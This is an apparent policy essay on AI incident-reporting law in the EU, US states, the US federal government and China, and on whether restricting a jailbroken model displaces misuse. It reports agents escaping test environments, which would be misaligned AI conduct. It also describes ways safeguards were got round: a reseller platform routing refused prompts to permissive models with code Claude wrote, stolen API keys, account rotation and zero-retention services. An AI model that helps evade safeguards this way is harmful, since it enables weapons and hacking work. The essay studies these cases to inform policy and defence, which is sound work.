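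The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about agents that had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said requests for information always come first and investigations could follow. On 24 November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

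The Commission therefore has the clearest legal power to restrict a model, but it hasn't shown that it can use that power within hours.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident to do so, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The kind of incident most relevant to misuse by people is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A California State Assembly analysis describes such risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

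California's harm threshold for reporting is very high. Suppose a criminal uses a jailbreak to shut down a hospital's computers, causing three deaths and $20 million in damage. The developer would probably not have to report this in California, because the harm is far below the threshold and a person controlled the attack. Under the EU code, the same deaths would require a report within 10 days, and perhaps within two days if the hospital counted as critical infrastructure and the disruption was irreversible.

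The deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The shorter deadline doesn't make an unused jailbreak count as an incident.

The report can be short. Counsel Stack, a legal research site, lists four items: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The Office of Emergency Services must also let members of the public report incidents, so an independent researcher can report a jailbreak there even if it doesn't meet the definition. The state can pass developers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

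SB 53 also requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text METR quotes. If a developer promised in its framework to restrict a model within a day of confirming a severe jailbreak, failing to do so would break the law. But the frameworks contain few promises of this kind about released models. The duty may even discourage developers from adding them, since they would then be legally bound to keep them.

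New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe its text as nearly identical to California's SB 53, so it probably doesn't cover a jailbreak that has harmed nobody. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. For a company that earns billions, either fine is small next to the revenue from a flagship model. The shorter deadline will help officials respond to an attack, but it probably won't help them prevent the first one.

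President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues say that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress.

### What the US federal government can do

The executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse. Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Access is voluntary and comes before release, so the order doesn't require a company to tell anyone about a jailbreak it discovers in a model it has already released.

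The White House had finalised its framework for testing new models by the beginning of August, but in September it still hadn't published the framework or said when it would. Outsiders don't know what standards the government applies, and neither the government nor the developer has to release the results or even say whether the developer took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". From this the public can learn that a review happened, but not whether the testers broke the safeguards or what OpenAI would have had to do if they had.

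The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. It argues mainly that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Publication would also help developers outside the programme, who can't prepare for the standard without seeing it.

The government used export controls to restrict Fable 5 after its release, but these controls are poorly suited to a hosted model because its users never receive the weights.

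The government could defend such an order by arguing that using a model amounts to receiving the technology inside it, but asking a model questions doesn't let a user run or copy it. The government could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. That is more plausible for a working exploit than for advice about a tenancy agreement, and the June order covered both. CNAS says that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, so no earlier case settles whether either argument would hold.

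Even if the order was lawful, export controls work poorly as a general power to recall a model, because a company that could check its users' nationality could lawfully keep serving every American.

### CNAS's standing process for jailbreak reports

CNAS wants the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to deal with jailbreaks through a permanent process. The two agencies would meet model providers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, which can shift within weeks, as it did in early 2026.

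The same two agencies would receive new reports, reproduce the attack, test it on other companies' models and grade it. They would then share the result across the government and authorise publication when the security risk was low enough.

The proposal doesn't require developers to report anything, so the agencies would depend on companies and researchers volunteering information. It also sets no deadlines. CNAS accepts that the process "would not make decisions for the government", so a president or commerce secretary could receive a low severity grade and still shut the model off, though the grade would make that harder to defend.

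It is also unclear what "authorise" would mean for an independent researcher, who can publish without the agencies' permission unless a law or an agreement she has signed forbids it. The agencies could give her reasons to wait, such as a firm date for finishing their assessment. The NSA's role may deter some researchers, because the agency also gathers foreign intelligence and might want to keep a jailbreak of a foreign company's model secret for its own use.

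### China's four phases

Chinese officials have started to plan for AI incidents as part of the system they use for natural disasters and epidemics. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues describe how the country's Emergency Response Law divides a response into four phases, and suggest what AI developers and regulators could do in each:

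1. Prevention and preparedness: developers decide which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards, and set up channels for warning the authorities.
2. Monitoring and early warning: they test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests.
3. Response and rescue: they fix the problem, restrict or suspend access, and report to regulators or the public.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: they investigate without looking for someone to blame, update their safeguards, and rehearse past incidents and near misses.

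The standards committee TC260 adopted the four phases in guidelines for generative AI services issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover cyberattacks generated with AI. They recommend that providers automatically monitor prompts and answers in real time. This is closer to a plan for jailbreaks than anything in the American state laws, because a provider following it would look for misuse before serious harm occurred. But the guidelines are only advice, and it is not clear whether an unused jailbreak would count as an incident at any of the four levels.

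China's binding rules mostly apply before release. Since 2023, providers whose models could influence public opinion have had to register them and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues say that current regulations also require incident reporting but mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain a safety framework with thresholds set in advance. Voluntary promises haven't achieved this. The three Chinese companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks hadn't done so, and a survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk tests.

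Chinese regulators can still act fast without thresholds. In early 2026, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments, and central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. They were worried about data security, not jailbreaks, and they restricted the users because anyone could already download the software. A government can respond to an open model by controlling how its own offices use it, but this doesn't stop criminals from using it.

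### Binding rules or confidential cooperation?

One argument for written legal powers is fairness. If a law specifies what evidence justifies a restriction, a developer can prepare for it, a court can check whether officials followed it, and a competitor whose model has the same weakness can expect the same treatment. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. Officials would benefit too, because a company with a clear legal duty has less reason to spend hours disputing the government's authority to make a request.

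Companies also neglect voluntary promises, and not only in China. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the safety frameworks they promised.

Supporters of voluntary arrangements can argue that they take less time to set up than laws. The White House went from an executive order to a finished testing framework in about two months, while the RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. A confidential process can also change as soon as testers learn something new, and companies may reveal more about their weaknesses if they expect them to stay private. If officials published their exact tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could work out what the tests didn't cover.

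These are good reasons to keep prompts and test questions secret, but not to hide the criteria for restricting a model. The EU code already makes this distinction. Signatories give the AI Office their Model Reports, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. They also publish a summary where it helps to assess or reduce the risk, leaving out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should ease companies' legal concerns about reporting.

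Requiring companies to report incidents doesn't guarantee that officials will be well informed. The Commission learned of some incidents from the press, even though the companies were legally required to report serious ones. Virkkunen said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Similarly, a developer can't report a jailbreak it hasn't noticed.

On balance, developers should have a legal duty to report the most severe jailbreaks before anyone gets hurt. None of the Western laws described here requires a report that early. A duty to report every jailbreak would go too far, since a single test like FAR.AI's can produce hundreds for one model. A workable rule might require a report within 72 hours when a jailbreak gives attackers a dangerous ability they couldn't get elsewhere, and let the developer group similar techniques together.

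The power to restrict a model could have a time limit. For example, officials could suspend access for seven days on incomplete evidence, but would have to publish their reasons and meet a higher standard to continue. Under that rule, the government would have had to justify keeping its June restriction in place for a second week.

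## Does restricting one model stop misuse or move it elsewhere?

When a developer or a government shuts off one model, the people who were misusing it can switch to another. Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try a competitor's model, download an open-weight model, or go back to the tools that hackers used before AI. On this view, a restriction deprives misusers only of what the blocked model could do beyond the best substitute.

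In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI expects attackers who are refused by one model to try several others until they find one with weak safeguards, settle for something less harmful, or attract enough attention for security staff to catch them. Everyone's safety therefore depends heavily on the capable model with the weakest safeguards that attackers can access.

### What a restriction is worth

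Suppose 100 people want to use a model for an attack. With that model 30% would succeed, and with the best substitute 20% would. If the developer blocks them and they all switch to the substitute, the restriction prevents 10 of the 30 successful attacks. If 40 give up and the other 60 switch, 12 succeed, and the restriction prevents 18.

In general, if N people try, p is their chance of success with the blocked model, s is their chance with the substitute, and g is the share who give up, the restriction prevents

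N × [p − (1 − g) × s]

successful attacks. The displacement argument treats g as zero and s as nearly equal to p. That is about right for a committed group that wants something several models do equally well. It also fits the June jailbreak, if Anthropic's tests were accurate, because weaker models could find the same flaws.

The argument that restricting one model just moves misuse elsewhere is much weaker for people who act on impulse or don't know how to run a model themselves, since more of them will give up. It is also weaker when the restricted model is far more capable than the others.

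Two models that seem almost equally useful on a single step can differ much more on a long task. If an attack has 20 steps and one failure ends it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes only 12%.

An attacker can recover some of that difference by using both models. Suppose 15 of the 20 steps look innocent enough that the stronger model helps with them. The attacker then needs the weaker model only for the other five, and the chance of finishing all 20 is about 27%. A safeguard that detects only the openly harmful steps therefore loses much of the benefit of restricting the stronger model.

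A developer's restriction can matter even if it has no effect on its own. If five companies offer equally capable models, restricting four of them does nothing against an attacker who will try all five. Restricting the fifth then forces the attacker onto a worse model, but only because the other four are already restricted. Companies therefore have a reason to adopt common standards rather than wait for one another.

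### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models limit what restrictions on closed models can achieve, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. Researchers usually compare the two by lag, the number of months open-weight models take to match the best closed models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general capabilities index. The gap was 8 points, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

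In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two leading open-weight models from China. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. The stronger of the two, GLM-5.2, came out in June and did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

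In a 32-step test on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. This would be expected if long tasks magnify small differences. However, AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used few networks, and it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a later figure for the newer GLM-5.3. The main estimates are:

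| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

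AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models released from January to September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on AISI's tests. Epoch AI uses different tests, so its October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

A lag in months is also an imperfect measure of how much capability attackers lack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. A six-month lag leaves attackers much further behind just after a jump than in a slow year. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

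The British and American government institutes jointly tested a later open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive hacking. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits. For the hardest hacking tasks, then, restrictions on the leading closed models still kept attackers from capabilities they couldn't get from a downloadable model.

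But the substitutes are cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it can't do the task at all.

### What did defenders do with the time?

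AISI estimates that restricting today's best model gives defenders four to seven months, and how much this helps depends on how they use the time. A hospital that needs five months to replace its vulnerable equipment would be ready if it had seven months, but exposed for a month if it had four.

Some of that time has gone into giving defenders a head start, through programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak and the limited release of Mythos. AISI also notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences, but AISI doesn't measure how many have done so.

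A result from October suggests that defenders still have a serious problem. When developers of an open-source program fix a flaw, the fix can appear in the public code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes to Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim.

Turning a fix into an exploit is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look. A defender can therefore find and fix a flaw early, yet still expose users by publishing the fix before it reaches them. Further restrictions on closed models wouldn't help, since anyone can download GLM-5.3. Software makers would have to deliver updates sooner after publishing a fix, or keep the fix private until the update is ready.

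AI developers can also switch models when a safeguard gets in their way. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, accuses Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, of trying to copy the hacking abilities of American models before it released GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Zhipu started with Fable 5 but gave up because the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees then moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

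If this is accurate, weak protection on one closed model can shorten the lag for everyone, because the copied abilities may end up in a model that anyone can download. But Anthropic is describing a competitor, and it says Zhipu used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much the copying contributed to GLM-5.3.

### What happened after a block or a ban

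Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found some cases by following up on requests that a classifier had blocked. It found others through tips, as when a research group exposed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to a Kenyan political campaign after the people behind it returned to OpenAI's platform.

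In the clearest example of displacement, a classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The application proposed dual-use research that would have changed the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to spread more easily and evade the immune system. The researchers it named were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

The request had come through a platform that sold covert access to American models to dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. When Claude refused a sensitive request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network, and told other AI companies and governments about it.

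The operator returned within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. He also added a test to check that prompts Claude would normally reject went to a more permissive model instead. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

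In another case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so all his exchanges were with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that they gave him mostly clerical help, far less than a stronger model could have.

This is consistent with the displacement argument. The researcher kept working, but with a worse assistant, so the safeguards were useful even though they didn't stop him. Anthropic doesn't claim that he or the other scientists meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the scientists' names and institutions partly because it was uncertain of their aims.

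The remaining three biology cases involved smallpox-related viruses, venoms and toxins. The classifiers did little to stop this work. One customer of a reseller had Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic had designed its classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known biological weapons, so this restriction couldn't push these users elsewhere.

Bans had mixed effects in other fields:

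| Operation | How long it ran | What limited the ban |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 political and media organisations | A month | He used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers |
| Alibaba's copying of Claude's reasoning | At least May to July 2026 | It moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first |
| Fake news aimed at rural Bangladesh | Not stated | One person had already rotated through 29 accounts |
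| Phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Not stated | The finished system runs on local models |

Even if a banned user doesn't switch to another model, software they have already built may keep working. In the Malian case, a consultant used Claude to write surveillance software that doesn't need Claude to run. Anthropic's ban stopped further design work but left the surveillance in place. An engineering cell in Yemen had likewise built an offline toolkit for simulating missiles before Anthropic banned its accounts.

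Stolen API keys also make identity checks less useful. The activity appears to come from an honest customer, who gets the bill, and the attacker can switch to another key when one stops working. Checking new users wouldn't have stopped the French-speaking activist, so companies also have to protect existing keys.

### What OpenAI's reports add

OpenAI has seen similar switching. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that came back after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that some groups use different models at different points in their work.

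These groups may have used different models for different tasks, such as one for propaganda text and another for video, rather than to avoid refusals. Either way, people who already use several models can replace a blocked one more quickly than people who rely on one.

Many of them could also do without AI. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability". For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers in Cambodia who used a fake dating agency to target young Indonesian men, with both messages they prompted by hand and an automated chatbot. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators of an influence campaign asked for code to automate logins and manage several social media platforms.

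Losing the model would slow such groups down, but they would still know how to run a scam. Anthropic agrees that none of the hacking operations in its September report relied on a completely new technique, but it argues that speed matters more now because one person can run campaigns that used to need a team. If that is right, slowing attackers down may prevent many attacks, even ones they know how to carry out themselves.

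### Why the reports can't measure displacement

The companies chose these cases. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel activity it has found, rather than typical misuse, so readers can't use them to estimate what share of banned users come back. Anthropic also uses the report to argue for policies, including trusted access and data retention, which gives it a reason to prefer cases that support them.

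A bigger problem is that a developer can't see what people do after they leave. Someone who gives up after a ban looks the same as someone who moves to an open-weight model. The developer can identify returning users only if it recognises them. The reports can therefore prove that displacement happens, but can't show how often, and they will almost never record an attacker who stopped.

The total number of bans doesn't show whether misuse stopped or moved elsewhere. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The nearly eightfold rise could reflect more misuse, better detection, or more fake accounts per person. Alibaba alone had nearly 5,000 accounts in its first pool. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by type of misuse, and it also bans people for other reasons, such as living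 in a country it doesn't serve.

Some of those bans were mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is the true error rate, because honest users probably appeal more often than guilty ones and many people who lose an account by mistake won't appeal.

Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts are a better basis for describing attackers' methods than a few striking cases, but they include only the people Anthropic caught.

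The September cases also provide little evidence about the strongest safeguards. Apart from one case of illicit copying, they involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. Attackers may have avoided Fable because of its safeguards, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

Developers could measure displacement better by working together. After a ban, one company could share technical traces of the account with the others, which could publish how many banned groups they recognised on their own services within three months. Companies already exchange such information in individual cases. The count would miss people who moved to open-weight models, but it would give a minimum for how many groups moved elsewhere.

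### The price of monitoring

A developer can't recognise a returning abuser without some record of what people do. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, but many businesses prefer zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. The virology platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through similar services after the ban.

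In another case, a Chinese company used Claude to play users of more than 20 dating apps while telling customers they were talking to real people. Each exchange looked like ordinary role play. Investigators had to look at many exchanges together to see that over 4,700 invented people had talked to at least 25,000 customers in two weeks.

The privacy objection is that almost everyone whose data the company stores has done nothing wrong. A law firm may have promised its clients confidentiality, and a start-up may be working on a product it hasn't announced. Thieves can steal stored conversations, and governments can demand them. Anthropic says the official requests it handles may cover the content of conversations. If a service has 10 million conversations a day and keeps each one for 30 days, it holds 300 million at any time.

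Anthropic's own report shows how much a provider can learn, which gives customers some reason to worry. The company says researchers sometimes reveal secrets to Claude by accident and considers this useful for defence, but a chemist with an unpatented drug would see it as a risk.

Anthropic replies that it can't tell from a single request what advanced biology work is for, so it wants information about the account and institution, and enough stored data to notice misuse. This is convincing for dual-use work, where the classifiers let three of the five biology cases through, but less so for storing unrelated requests, such as a lawyer's questions about a lease.

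A 30-day record would cover much of a project that lasts several weeks, but someone who spreads his questions evenly over six months never has more than a sixth of them on file. A careful attacker can also switch to a service that stores nothing, or run an open-weight model on his own computer.

Honest customers can leave for the same reason. AISI lists private hosting, with no data sent back to the developer, among the benefits of open-weight models. A hospital that can't let a developer store its data for 30 days might choose an open-weight model, which it would then run without the developer's monitoring or classifiers.

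A developer could reduce the drawbacks of retention by keeping only the conversations that a classifier flags, but under that policy it would have deleted most of the evidence about the dating apps. It could instead offer zero retention to customers whose identity and work it has checked, which would suit a hospital or a law firm. The virologists reached Claude through a company that resells access, so offering zero retention to such companies would be riskier unless they had to check and monitor their own customers.
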